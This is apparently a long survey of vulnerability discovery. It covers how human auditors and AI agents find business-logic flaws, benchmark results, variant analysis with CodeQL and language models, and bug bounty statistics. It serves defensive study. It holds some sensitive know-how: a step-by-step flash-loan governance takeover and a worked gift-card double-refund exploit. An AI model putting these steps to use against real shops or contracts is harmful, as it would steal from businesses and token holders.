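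Outside finance, researchers have to build an oracle for each flaw. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 132 business-logic vulnerabilities from ordinary applications. One was in Graylog, a log-management program, where a user with few privileges could create an access token that belonged to an administrator. The server's reply looked the same as when users created tokens for themselves, so to grade this flaw the researchers needed a check that compared the requester with the token's owner, and a human-reviewed specification of who may create tokens for whom. They needed a different check and specification for each of the other flaws.

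The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, found 23% of these flaws. This figure is not directly comparable with the smart contract results because the agents had only 20 minutes and the researchers had disguised the applications to prevent recall. Restoring the real names raised the success rate on 20 of the flaws from 21% to 41%.

### Flaws that bring no profit

An attacker can destroy money without gaining any. In November 2017, a user took control of code that many Parity wallets on Ethereum depended on and deleted it, apparently by accident. The wallets could no longer pay anything out, and more than 500,000 ETH, then worth around $150 million, has been stuck in them ever since. The user's balance didn't rise, so a profit oracle, which checks whether an attacker gains money, would miss this. Some static analyzers look for contracts that can receive money but never release it, but they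 can't easily distinguish a mistake from an intentional lock, such as savings that nobody may touch until a certain date.

Attacks on governance are difficult for a different reason. Many projects let token holders vote on changes to the contract or on who controls it. Zhang and colleagues give the code of a contract that lets anyone propose himself as the new owner. Holders have two days to vote for him by depositing their tokens, and he wins if the contract then holds more than half of all tokens. The voting function then closes, but anyone can still send tokens directly to the contract. An attacker can propose himself, wait two days, and take a flash loan of more than half the tokens. In the same transaction, he sends them to the contract, ends the vote, becomes owner, and withdraws the tokens to repay the loan.

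This attack might well make a profit, but a test can detect it only if two days pass between transactions. Nearly every case in CyberChainBench fits in a single transaction, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't represent governance manipulation. EVMbench leaves out attacks that depend on precise timing. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about governance attacks. Someone who abuses a vote to block a rival's proposal may also never receive any money, however long the test runs.

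Other flaws divide money unfairly without giving an attacker a reason to act. Suppose an exchange gives each new depositor slightly too few shares, so a little of her money goes to the existing depositors. No single transaction makes anyone noticeably richer. The same code would be correct if the exchange meant to charge an entry fee, so anyone looking for the flaw has to find out whether it did.

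Such flaws are rare in attack records. Of the 127 attacks that Chaliasos and colleagues studied, three involved governance, four involved unfair terms for people who supply money to an exchange, and one involved frozen funds. However, attackers have little interest in a flaw that pays them nothing. Audit reports would be a better place to count these flaws, since an auditor can report one whether or not anyone could profit from it.

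## How expert auditors find vulnerabilities

An auditor who suspects that an exchange gives new depositors too few shares has to work out what the exchange was supposed to do, because there is no crash or profit to confirm the error. To study how experts do this, researchers have interviewed them, watched them work, and given many reviewers the same code.

### Interviews and observation

For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed 15 white-hat hackers, who attack systems with permission, and 10 software testers about how they look for vulnerabilities. Both groups described much the same process. They gather information about a program, learn how it works, identify where an outsider can supply input, and explore those places until they recognize something wrong. But their results differed, which the researchers attribute mainly to experience and the security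 knowledge that comes with it.

For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched 16 experienced reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code or documentation. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analyzed malicious software, and one did both. Each participant chose a program they had recently studied and repeated the steps on a shared screen while an interviewer asked about their decisions. The sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, but the original work had taken from several hours to weeks. The researchers divide the process into three phases.

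The first is an overview, in which the reverse engineer decides which parts of the program deserve attention. Fifteen of the 16 participants began by listing the text strings in the program and the system functions it calls. One started a program and saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version. He noticed there was nowhere to enter a license code, so he concluded that the program must check the license over the internet. He then searched the code for the words in the pop-up, because he expected the check to be near them.

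In the second phase, they scan individual components for "beacons", familiar patterns that suggest what a piece of code does. This produces specific questions. One participant wondered whether he could make a program read memory that it had never filled. The main function reserved space for a value, called a second function to fill it, and then read it. Without running the program, he traced the four paths through the second function. Two wrote the value, and the other two returned −1 without writing it. Returning −1 made the main function exit before it read anything, so his idea was wrong.

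The third phase consists of small experiments. Thirteen participants ran the program under chosen conditions to test a hypothesis. One suspected that a piece of malware used a cipher called Blowfish, so he compared how the malware and a public version of Blowfish processed a file of zeros. Participants then return to the second phase with their results, which suggest new questions. Six participants described varying a program's inputs by hand, but only one described automated fuzzing, which he saved until he understood the inputs well enough to know where to aim it.

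Votipka and colleagues warn that a study of this kind can't show how common or effective a process is. The participants also chose what to demonstrate, and probably preferred work that went well. Many of the examples concern memory or program structure, not business rules. An auditor of an online shop has an easier start because she can read the source code and ask the developers what it is for.

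### Strategies for reading code

The standard textbook on auditing is *The Art of Software Security Assessment* by Mark Dowd, John McDonald and Justin Schuh. It groups reading strategies into three families, which Švenda (2019) summarizes for students in *Security Code Review*.

Code comprehension strategies start from the code. The auditor follows untrusted input from where it enters, or reads a module line by line. Line-by-line reading works on short modules but is exhausting, and tired readers overlook things.

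With candidate point strategies, the auditor lists suspicious places, perhaps by running a static analyzer or searching for words like "password", and then examines each one. The shop's invoice page would probably never be on the list, because it contains nothing suspicious.

Design generalization strategies are meant to find logic and design flaws. The auditor reads the implementation and infers the design behind it. If every page in the shop except the invoice page shows logged-in customers only their own records, she can infer that the designers intended this restriction and ask why the invoice page lacks it.

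Before choosing which code to read, auditors usually write down the system's assets (what is worth stealing or damaging), its roles (who may do what) and a threat model, which describes the attackers the system should withstand. They also mark trust boundaries, the places where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. For example, there is a trust boundary between a customer's browser and an online shop's server, so the server has to check whatever the browser sends.

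An auditor can work down from the design documents or up from the code. Švenda notes that working down gives good results if the documents are accurate, which they usually aren't. Working up doesn't depend on them, but it means reading a lot of code that has nothing to do with security. Many auditors therefore combine the two. *Code Inspections*, a set of slides from RIT, builds the reviewer's checklist from assets, threats, malicious actors and ways to abuse the system. It advises looking for missing code more than wrong code. If the developers forgot one check, they probably forgot similar ones elsewhere.

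### What auditors have to understand

Dowd, Mehta and Wheeler (2006), in *The Science of Code Auditing*, give the example of a Windows function that opens files users request, but rejects the name ".config" and any name that contains two dots in a row. The programmer presumably meant to stop users from reading the configuration file, and seems to have assumed that the file has only one name. But Windows normally ignores case in file names and the comparison in the code doesn't, so a request for ".CONFIG" passes the check and opens the file.

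To find this flaw by understanding the program, an auditor needs a model of the intended rule, *R*, and a model of what the programmer assumed, *A*. The code is typically safe under the assumption:

if *A* holds, then *R* holds

She then looks for a situation an attacker can create in which *A* is false and the code breaks *R*. Much older and larger failures fit the same description. Euler's developers apparently assumed that nobody could gain by giving money away, and people who trusted the Needham–Schroeder protocol assumed that honest users would not open sessions with an attacker.

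Auditors learn the intended rules from developers, standards, documents and their knowledge of similar systems. They mostly have to infer the programmers' assumptions from the code, because people rarely write down what they take for granted. Comments help, but Dowd and colleagues warn that they can mislead, and an auditor who believes a comment may adopt an assumption she should be questioning.

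Švenda's slides describe a case in which maintainers of Debian, a version of Linux, misunderstood the purpose of some code. Two analysis tools had warned that OpenSSL's random number generator used uninitialized memory, which is normally a mistake. The maintainers silenced the warnings by removing code that also supplied most of the generator's randomness. For almost two years, Debian systems could generate only about 262,000 different SSH keys, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The tools were right that the generator used uninitialized memory, but the maintainers needed to know why it did.

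Experts sometimes recognize a flaw from memory instead of reasoning it out. Dowd and colleagues list pattern recognition alongside understanding of the application as a reason for successful audits, and the reverse engineers relied on beacons in every scan. An auditor who notices a missing ownership check within seconds may be remembering dozens of earlier ones. This weakens the claim that experts find logic flaws by understanding the system, since part of their skill is a store of examples that a machine could also learn. But memory only helps the auditor decide where to look, and she still has to know that the records are private before she can call the missing check a flaw.

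### A gift card refunded twice

Suppose the online shop also sells gift cards, which it sends by email immediately, and hires an auditor to examine its refunds. A customer can return an unused card, or cancel a whole order before the shop ships the physical goods in it. Two functions handle this:

```python
def refund_card(card):
    if card.status != "unused":
        return "refused"
    card.status = "void"
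    pay(card.order.customer, card.price)

def cancel_order(order):
    if order.shipped or order.cancelled:
        return "refused"
    if any(card.status == "spent" for card in order.cards):
        return "refused"
    order.cancelled = True
    for card in order.cards:
        card.status = "void"
    pay(order.customer, order.total)
```

The auditor starts with the assets, which are the shop's money and the value stored on the cards. The roles are the buyer, the person who receives the card, and the shop's support staff. The main trust boundary is between the browser and the server, because a buyer can send requests in any order, regardless of which buttons the website shows. The auditor then writes down the rules that refunds should obey and looks for the code that enforces each one.

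| Rule | Where the code enforces it |
|---|---|
| Only the buyer can get a refund | The pages that call the two functions |
| Nobody gets a refund for a spent card | The status checks in both functions |
| Nobody can spend a refunded card | Both functions make the card void, and the checkout rejects void cards |
| Refunds for an order never exceed what the buyer paid | Nowhere |

The shop never wrote down the last rule. The auditor knows it from her general knowledge of shops and asks the owner to confirm it. The empty entry doesn't prove there is a flaw, because the other checks might happen to guarantee the rule, so she has to look for a sequence of requests that breaks it.

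Returning the same card twice fails because the first return voids it. Spending the card and then cancelling the order also fails, because `cancel_order` checks for spent cards. But that check suggests the programmer thought a card in an open order must be either unused or spent, and a returned card is neither. The auditor next hypothesizes that a buyer can return the card and then cancel the order that contained it.

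She tests this on a copy of the shop. First she orders a $100 gift card and a $20 mug, cancels the order normally, and gets $120 back, which confirms that cancellation works as she thinks. Then she places the same order, returns the card for $100, and cancels the order before the mug ships. The server finds no spent card and refunds the full $120, so she has received $220 for an order that cost her $120.

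The attack works only if she refunds the card before she cancels, because cancelling voids the card and `refund_card` rejects void cards. Each function would pass its own tests, since each works correctly when nobody has used the other. A tool that tried random sequences of purchases and refunds could find the flaw, provided someone told it to compare each buyer's refunds with her payments.

The quickest repair would be to make `cancel_order` accept only orders whose cards are all unused. This would stop the attack, but a customer who had honestly returned her card could no longer cancel the mug. It's better to subtract earlier refunds from the final payment inside `pay`, so that the rule also covers any refund function the shop adds later.

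### How reliable expert reviewers are

Matthew Finifter's dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 people to review the same small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, and none of the reviewers found them all. The reviewers' effectiveness was low overall and varied significantly, and neither experience nor education predicted it.

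Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the variation may therefore come from how willing they were to report a suspicion rather than how well they understood the code.

The 30 reviewers were web developers, so specialist auditors might do better. The seven vulnerabilities were of well-known types: SQL injections, flaws that let an attacker run a script in another user's browser, and flaws that let a malicious website send requests in a logged-in user's name. Reviewers missed these even though any web security course teaches the patterns. The experiment provides little evidence about logic flaws, where experience may matter more. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) describes leading auditors as examining business logic in depth and less experienced ones as often staying with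 surface patterns, but it offers this as a description of the market and does not measure the difference.

Reviewers find many more vulnerabilities when they are told to look for them. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 people reviewed a code change that contained two vulnerabilities. Of those who received no instruction about security, 3% found the first and 21% found the second. Of those told to focus on security, some of whom also got a checklist, about 46% found the first and 62% found the second. One participant admitted to concentrating on structure and readability. Many of the reviewers evidently knew enough to find the flaws but weren't looking for them.

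### "Found by experts" as a standard

People often compare a tool with what experts can find, but this may mean what a typical expert finds or what at least one of many experts finds. If each reviewer has a probability *p* of finding a flaw, and their results are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each reviewer had the 46% chance from *Less is More*, five working independently would have a 95% chance of finding the first vulnerability between them. With the 3% chance, five would have only a 14% chance. But reviewers are not independent, because they learn from the same books and make the same assumptions, so extra reviewers help less than the formula predicts. They help least with flaws that rest on an assumption everybody shares. Price manipulation in smart contracts may be an example, since when anyone in an audit contest reported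 such a bug, usually only one auditor did.

Time also limits audits. According to Švenda, a good reviewer covers 100 to 1,000 lines of code an hour. The median application in the benchmark used to test ABSENTIA had 151,000 lines of server code, so one person would need 151 to 1,510 hours to read it once, or about four to 38 weeks at 40 hours a week. Most clients won't pay for that, so auditors choose what to read and may miss a flaw in a part that seemed unimportant. Agents that work through an application route by route are attractive partly because they don't have to leave parts unread.

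An audit report lists what particular people found in a limited time. A clean report lowers the probability of a flaw, but how much depends on how likely those people were to find it, which is usually unknown. Compound's lending code passed nine rounds of auditing and formal verification with a costly error still in it.

### Auditing with AI assistants

Reverse engineers increasingly use language models built into their tools, such as the aiDAPal add-on for the code analysis program IDA Pro, according to the research institute EURECOM's summary of its study with two universities (*Decompiling the Synergy*, 2025). The study itself, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 153 practitioners, then recorded more than 109 hours of 24 novices and 24 experts working on two programs written as exercises. The main measure was how many of seven points about a program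 a participant understood, divided by the time taken.

Basque and colleagues report that novices understood the programs about twice as fast with a language model's help, which brought them up to the experts' level. Most of the benefit came from the model's summaries of individual functions. Experts gained almost nothing, perhaps because they could already see what the summaries described.

Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, later gave the same two programs to nine models working alone. One program manages encrypted files. To defeat it, an analyst must notice that a crafted file path exposes the administrator's password hash and that the program derives its encryption keys weakly. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human group on both programs, allowing for chance. The other six models did so less consistently or not at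 all.

The human analysts followed calls from one function to the next and kept returning to functions they had already seen, while the successful models jumped around the program, fetched large amounts of code and rarely revisited any of it. The analysts' rereading may therefore be a way to cope with limited human memory rather than a necessary part of understanding a program. Models also have memory limits. Doria and colleagues checked several groups of real programs, 4,000 in total, and found that between 1.9% and 39.1% of the programs in each group were too large for a model to hold at once, even with room for a million tokens (short pieces of text).

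Smart contract auditors can now download "skills", which are written methods for an AI agent to follow. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) examined 83 of them. Of these, 73 have the agent use a software tool, even if it is just a text search. Only 19 use dedicated vulnerability analyzers, and all 19 include static analysis. Most of the skills therefore rely on the model to recognize flaws by reading the code.

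Peng and colleagues suggest that audit firms have agents check first for familiar problems, such as missing access controls and simple reentrancy, and reserve their auditors for flaws specific to one project. The auditors would also tell the agent how the project is supposed to work and question its suspicious findings. In EVMbench's experiments, hints about the mechanism of a flaw raised GPT-5.2's exploit score from 62.5% to 76.4%, and more detailed hints raised it to 95.8%. The detailed hints probably revealed much of the answer, so the smaller gain better indicates how much an auditor's explanation might help. Peng and colleagues based their division of work on what agents missed in early 2026, and newer models have since exploited flaws of the kind that the proposal leaves to auditors.

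## Variant analysis

An auditor who finds one missing check usually suspects that the same programmers forgot others. Variant analysis is a systematic way to follow up that suspicion. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* defines it as using a known vulnerability as a seed to find similar problems. A person works out the cause of the first flaw and writes it as a pattern, then a program searches for that pattern in far more code than anyone has time to read. This doesn't work for every kind of flaw, but where it does, an expert needs to find only the first example.

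### From one flaw to a useful pattern

Suppose an auditor has just found the flaw in the shop's `show_invoice` function. Trail of Bits' *Variant Analysis* advises starting with the root cause, meaning why the code is wrong. Here, the function uses a number from the request to fetch a private record and never checks that the record belongs to the logged-in customer. The symptom is that customers can see each other's invoices.

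She then writes a pattern that matches only the known flaw, and checks that it does. If it matches nothing, she has misunderstood the flaw. After that she makes the pattern more general and reads what it matches:

| Pattern | Matches | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The exact database query in `show_invoice` | 1 | 1 |
| Any lookup by a number from the request | 340 | 6 |
| Such a lookup in a table with an `owner_id` column, if the code never checks that column | 14 | 5 |
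| The same, leaving out pages that only staff can open | 7 | 5 |

The first pattern is too narrow to find anything new, and the second is so broad that it also matches product pages and public notices. Trail of Bits recommends changing one element at a time, because when several change at once, as they do here, it's hard to tell which one caused the false alarms. It also suggests that auditors stop broadening a pattern once more than half of its matches are false alarms.

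The third pattern relies on the auditor's knowledge that this shop's programmers put an `owner_id` column in tables of private records. She reads the 14 matches (the triage step), finds that seven are staff pages, and refines the pattern to exclude them. The two remaining false alarms call an ownership check in another file. She has also lost a real flaw, because files attached to an order have no `owner_id` of their own. They belong to the order, and the order belongs to the customer.

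### Queries in CodeQL

Researchers used to do this work with grep, a text search program, and painstaking manual audits, according to a talk abstract from SPLASH (2020), a software conference. Grep can't search for "the code never checks that column", because that depends on what the code does, not how it is worded. The usual tool today is CodeQL, which a startup called Semmle developed and GitHub acquired in 2019. It turns a program into a database of its functions, variables and expressions and the connections between them. Researchers can query this database, and can run the same query on many projects at once. CodeQL's ready-made rules found none of the access-control flaws in the ABSENTIA benchmark, but in variant analysis the researcher writes a new rule for a flaw she already understands.

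Microsoft's *Vulnerability hunting with Semmle QL, part 1* (2018) gives some real queries. One concerns a test that C programmers use to find out whether a sum has grown too large for its storage and wrapped round to a small number:

`if (x + y < x)`

Checking whether a sum is less than one of its terms doesn't detect overflow in 16-bit numbers, because C converts them to a larger type before adding them. The sum of 65,535 and 1 is then 65,536, which is not less than 65,535, and the program may later store the result as 0. The query for this flaw looks for code that compares a sum with one of its terms, where both terms are shorter than 32 bits and the code doesn't convert the sum back to a short type. The flaw was first found in Chakra, the JavaScript engine in Microsoft's Edge browser. The query matched only the original flaw there, but it then found several more in other parts of Windows.

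Another query looks for code that gets the address of a block of memory from a web page's script, calls anything that might run JavaScript, and then uses the address. In one flaw of this kind, a function in Edge got such an address, then called Chakra to convert a second value from the script into a number. The script could supply conversion code that freed the block, leaving the function to use memory that was no longer reserved for it. CodeQL can work out which functions might run JavaScript by tracing which functions call which. The query found four more flaws, and Microsoft rated all of them critical.

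Neither query depends on the purpose of any Windows or Edge feature. Microsoft keeps such queries in a central repository and reruns them periodically, so they also find the same mistakes in code written later.

### Three meanings of "variant"

People use "variant" for flaws that are related in different ways. The easiest kind to search for is the same mistake in another place. Attackers exploited splwow64, a Windows program that helps older applications print, through one type of message that let the sender choose what memory the program copied, how much of it, and to where. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, shows that they later exploited nearly identical code for another message type. A query based on the first flaw would have had a good chance of finding the second.

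A variant can also be a bug that remains because the first fix was incomplete. Chrome's JavaScript compiler treated certain loop counters as integers throughout the loop. Its integers include +∞ and −∞, but adding those two gives NaN ("not a number"), which isn't an integer. The first patch checked whether the starting value plus the step could be NaN. An attacker could still pass this check by starting at 0 with a step of −∞, then change the step to +∞ inside the loop. According to Stone, getting the whole exploit working again required changing only a couple of lines.

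The simplest test for an incomplete fix is to run the original attack on the patched version. *X.js* (2026) describes doing this for JavaScript packages and finding 94 security advisories whose demonstration attack still worked on the version listed as fixed. Some of these advisories may just give the wrong version number, but two packages were still vulnerable in their latest releases, which had more than 980,000 and 500,000 weekly downloads.

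A fix that blocks the original attack may still be incomplete. PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, could load and run outside code in more than one way, and its developers guarded one of them. In the experiments in *Beyond the Patch* (2026), the original attack failed on version 4.6.31, but an attack through the unguarded route still worked until the next release stopped it.

In the third sense, a variant is the same false assumption in different code. Apple and Microsoft each started from Adobe's font software more than 20 years ago and developed their copies separately. In 2014 Microsoft learned that one font instruction in its version, which took a count of values *n*, mishandled negative counts, so a malicious font could read and overwrite memory. Six years later, attackers exploited a different instruction in Apple's version that also didn't allow for a negative *n*.

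Pattern queries have trouble finding flaws like these because a query has to describe something in the code, and an assumption often leaves no trace except a missing check, which differs from program to program. Someone could write a query for unchecked counts in font software, but would have to know which values are counts and where a negative one does harm. Other pairs of flaws have even less in common. Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol and the later attack on a draft of TLS 1.3 both work because an honest user willingly talks to a dishonest party. A person can see the similarity, but it's hard to imagine a code pattern based on one that would find the other.

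### How often attackers exploit variants

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, began yearly reviews of the zero-days detected in real attacks, starting with those of 2019, and other Google teams later took over the work. Stone counted six of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 (25%) as closely related to flaws that were already public. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) gave no percentage for that year's 58 but found only two of them novel. Stone (2022) also reported that at least nine of the 18 detected in 2022 by mid-June were variants. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives 17 of 41 (41%) for all of 2022.

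The reviewers judged each case by comparing the code and the inputs that triggered the flaws. They used "variant" broadly. The 2022 list includes a flaw in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, that developers had fully fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. It also includes a Firefox flaw related to a crash that fuzzing had found a year earlier. Stone acknowledges that one of the links she drew for 2020 is debatable, and doubts that attackers exploited another flaw on that year's list.

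The rise from 25% to 41% is therefore hard to interpret. Google suggests that attackers may be using more variants, developers may be patching less thoroughly, or defenders may have got better at noticing the connection. The figures also leave out undetected attacks. There seems to be no recent figure for comparison, since Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, count 90 zero-days in 2025 but don't say how many were variants.

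The reviews are weak evidence about logic flaws, because most of the zero-days were memory errors (39 of 58 in 2021). They do give good reason to look for variants before attackers do. Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi studied an Apple flaw that attackers had exploited in 2020, and found a close variant of it in December of that year. Attackers were using the same variant in 2021.

### Big Sleep's SQLite finding

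In 2024 language models were still poor at open-ended searches for vulnerabilities. Project Zero and Google DeepMind were building an agent called Big Sleep and thought variant analysis would suit it better, because a known flaw gives the model a definite theory to start from, that "there is probably another similar one somewhere" (Google Project Zero, 2024). They gave the agent recent changes to the database SQLite, with the developers' descriptions of them, and asked it to look for related problems that remained.

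SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 for the row ID. One function subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as an array index. When a query asked for a particular row ID, the index was −2, so the function wrote to memory before the start of the array. The agent wrote a one-line query that triggered the error, and SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the error reached an official release. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

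The flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from, so the change served as a hint about where to look rather than a pattern to match. Project Zero then failed to find the same flaw in 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built for SQLite would probably do at least as well as their agent. The flaw was also a crash bug. The agent had a version of SQLite with internal checks switched on, and one stopped the program as soon as the calculation went wrong.

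### Learning patterns from old patches

Writing a good query takes an expert's time, and language models can now do much of this work. *KNighter* (2025) describes a system in which a model reads a past Linux patch and writes a static checker for the mistake the patch corrected. The checkers found 92 new bugs in the Linux kernel that had existed for 4.3 years on average. Developers confirmed 77 of them, and 16 received CVE identifiers.

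In the BugStone system, the model also applies the rule. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) reports that 135 rules produced 22,568 possible violations in the Linux kernel. The researchers checked 400 and confirmed 246, or about 62%. If that rate held for the rest, nearly 14,000 of the violations would be real, though many might not be exploitable.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, extended the idea to software in general. They started with 19,325 high-severity CVE records, found the code changes that fixed 2,710 of them, and had language models turn these into 1,033 rules. Like the auditor in the shop, they had to choose how general to make each rule. A rule that matches every use of a function for running system commands is too broad, and one copied closely from a single patch misses the same flaw in slightly different code. The system also has to avoid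 treating the code a patch adds as the flaw, since that code is usually the safeguard.

A conventional program finds every place a rule might apply, and a small, cheap model judges each one separately. Stronger agents then try to trigger the flaws the model reports. On 14 programs, including FreeBSD and OpenSSL, this method produced 2,933 reports. The agents tested 2,125 of them, rejected 1,099, and got a visible sign of the flaw, such as a crash, for 644. They confirmed 62 as exploitable.

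Wu and colleagues also ran their system on an old version of the cryptography library wolfSSL. It found 33 of 64 vulnerabilities that were disclosed later, using the small model GPT-5 mini. Without the rules, OpenAI's security agent found 22 using the much stronger GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's found 15 using Claude Opus 4.8. The system's lead may come partly from reporting more findings, and the test covered only one library. Still, the results suggest that knowledge of past flaws can make up for a weaker model when the flaws are of a familiar kind.

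Other systems search for variants using an explanation of the flaw instead of a code pattern. LLaMA-Factory, a program for training language models, let users name a file of model data and loaded it unsafely, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code. A similar program, ms-swift, had the same flaw, but it put the file's name into a text command and ran the command as a separate process, which loaded the file. A tool that traces function calls would stop at the command. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes InfraScope, whose agents found the flaw by looking for the part of ms-swift that did the same job as the vulnerable code in LLaMA-Factory.

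Starting from eight known flaws, InfraScope reported 31 candidates across 20 projects, and 24 of the candidates were real. Claude Code found slightly more when given the same known flaws, but used over seven times as much text. Language models can therefore find some cases of the same false assumption in different code, at least when the two programs do similar work.

### Which flaws become searchable

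Variant analysis automates some expert knowledge. One of Wu and colleagues' rules comes from 13 vulnerabilities in different Python projects that all put outside text into a system command without making it safe. The projects have little else in common, but the cause looks much the same in each, and practically no program is meant to let strangers run commands. Microsoft's flaw with the freed memory block probably took insight to understand the first time, but a query then found four more.

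The same system missed a wolfSSL flaw in which the library could reuse a number that must be different for each encrypted message. Each encryption looks correct by itself, so no single place in the code matches a rule. Wu and colleagues don't intend their system to find one-off design flaws or violations of rules about a program's overall state, and they drop patches that are too specific to one project. When they tested an old version of the image library Pillow, 14 of 21 later-disclosed vulnerabilities never became candidates. Running the model again can't recover the eight that were missed because no rule covered that type of weakness.

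Variant analysis may only partly help a model find missing ownership checks. Wu and colleagues found one recurring pattern in seven Go vulnerabilities that MITRE classes as authorization bypass through a user-controlled key, which is essentially IDOR. The pattern points to a function that decodes incoming data. This can narrow the search, but the model must still determine whether the user should have access. The flaws their system later triggered were mainly injection, unsafe loading of data and memory errors, so there is little evidence yet that such a rule works well for IDOR.

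An ownership rule can work very well within a single application. Once the auditor has established that `owner_id` marks private records, the shop can run her final pattern on every new page without anyone having to rediscover the rule. But the pattern depends on a decision the shop made about its own customers. At the housing cooperative, where members may inspect every bill, the same search could return just as many matches, all of them false alarms.

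## What bug bounty data show

Bug bounty records may show what people can find that tools can't, because they cover flaws that a system's owner has missed. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organizations, has records of more than 580,000 valid vulnerabilities. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) argues that human reasoning is still essential for finding insecure direct object references (IDORs) and business logic flaws. HackerOne has an interest in that conclusion because it sells access to human researchers, but its figures are the most detailed available on which flaws bounty hunters report.

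### Growth and share

HackerOne's 2025 report covers July 2024 to June 2025, when the company recorded about 84,900 valid reports, 7% more than the year before, and its customers paid $81 million in rewards. About 28% of the reports concerned flaws of critical or high severity. HackerOne gives the number of reports and total rewards for 13 types of flaw, and the table below shows nine of them. The last two columns come from dividing HackerOne's figures.

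| Type of flaw | Valid reports | Change in a year | Share of all valid reports | Rewards per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 13,197 | −14% | 15.5% | $635 |
| Improper access control | 8,787 | +18% | 10.3% | $1,001 |
| IDOR | 6,016 | +29% | 7.1% | $1,265 |
| Business logic errors | 2,001 | +19% | 2.4% | $1,131 |
| Improper authentication | 1,737 | −9% | 2.0% | $1,355 |
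| SQL injection | 1,213 | −23% | 1.4% | $1,074 |
| Improper authorization | 1,168 | −9% | 1.4% | $823 |
| Code injection | 1,043 | −1% | 1.2% | $1,645 |
| Server-side request forgery | 822 | flat | 1.0% | $1,851 |

In cross-site scripting, an attacker puts his own script into a page that other people view. In server-side request forgery, he makes a server send requests for him. Scanners can test for both, and for the two kinds of injection.

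IDOR reports rose 29%, the most of the nine types, but still made up only about 7.1% of valid reports, up from 5.9%. Over five years, IDOR reports rose 116% and improper access control reports 66%, while cross-site scripting reports rose 10% and all valid reports 20%. Cross-site scripting is still the largest single type, but the three authorization types (improper access control, IDOR and improper authorization) together overtook it in 2025.

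Some of the growth could be relabelling. HackerOne attributes the fall in "improper authorization" to researchers and reviewers choosing more precise labels, such as IDOR. That can explain only a little of the growth, because improper authorization lost roughly 115 reports while the other two types gained about 2,700. Labels affect rankings more. HackerOne's older list, for June 2022 to June 2023, put improper access control first, with 13% of valid reports, because it split cross-site scripting, which was larger overall, into subtypes.

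HackerOne (2026) counts 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in rewards from July 2025 to June 2026. Its public summary doesn't divide these totals by type of flaw. HackerOne also reports that the number of valid reports still awaiting a fix rose 131% between 2024 and 2026, and the number of critical ones rose 123%, even though the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62. Both can happen if companies fix new reports quickly and leave old ones open, because the average covers only resolved reports. The backlog therefore measures how well companies keep up with repairs and is a poor guide to how many flaws hunters find.

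### What an average reward means

Dividing $89.1 million by 92,194 valid reports gives an average of about $966. The same calculation for 2025 gives $954, but HackerOne reports an average of $1,090 for that year, presumably because it leaves out reports that earned nothing. If so, about one in eight valid reports in 2025 was unpaid, which is plausible because some programs accept reports without offering money.

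A small share of programs also pays most of the total. In 2025 the ten highest-paying programs paid $21.6 million of the $81 million, and the top 100, out of more than 1,950, paid $51.4 million, so the average mostly reflects what about 5% of the programs pay.

HackerOne's table of rewards by industry can't show actual payments, and probably lists the maximum rewards that programs advertise. The table gives an average of $488,467 for a critical flaw in cryptocurrency and blockchain companies, with a 95th percentile of $2 million, but HackerOne reports that the industry paid only $953,505 in total that year.

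Averages also differ greatly between platforms. Wordfence (2026), a security company that runs a bounty for WordPress software, paid an average of $141.56 per accepted report in January 2026 and $195.52 in March, when its highest single reward was $3,726. Its payout totals imply about 150 paid reports in January and 320 in March. A hunter could earn several times as much for the same type of flaw by moving from WordPress add-ons to large companies' websites.

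Williams writes in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, on HackerOne's site, that flaws which require an understanding of the system tend to earn more. The table supports this only in part. An IDOR earned twice as much as a cross-site scripting flaw on average, but code injection and server-side request forgery earned more than either. Rewards seem to depend on how much damage a flaw could do, whether or not finding it takes insight. The average reward for business logic errors even fell, from about $1,420 to $1,130, as reports rose 19% and total rewards fell 5%.

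### Which flaws reach the data

Bounty hunters choose what to look for, and money affects that choice. HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a program cut its rewards by at least 20%, comparing the 12 weeks before and after each cut. Valid reports fell in 73% of programs, and by 22% on average. HackerOne also writes that critical reports "dropped by half", but according to Williams, half of the programs saw a decline in critical reports, which is about what chance would produce. The comparison also has no control group. A program might cut its rewards because hunters have already found most of the easy flaws, in which case reports would have fallen anyway.

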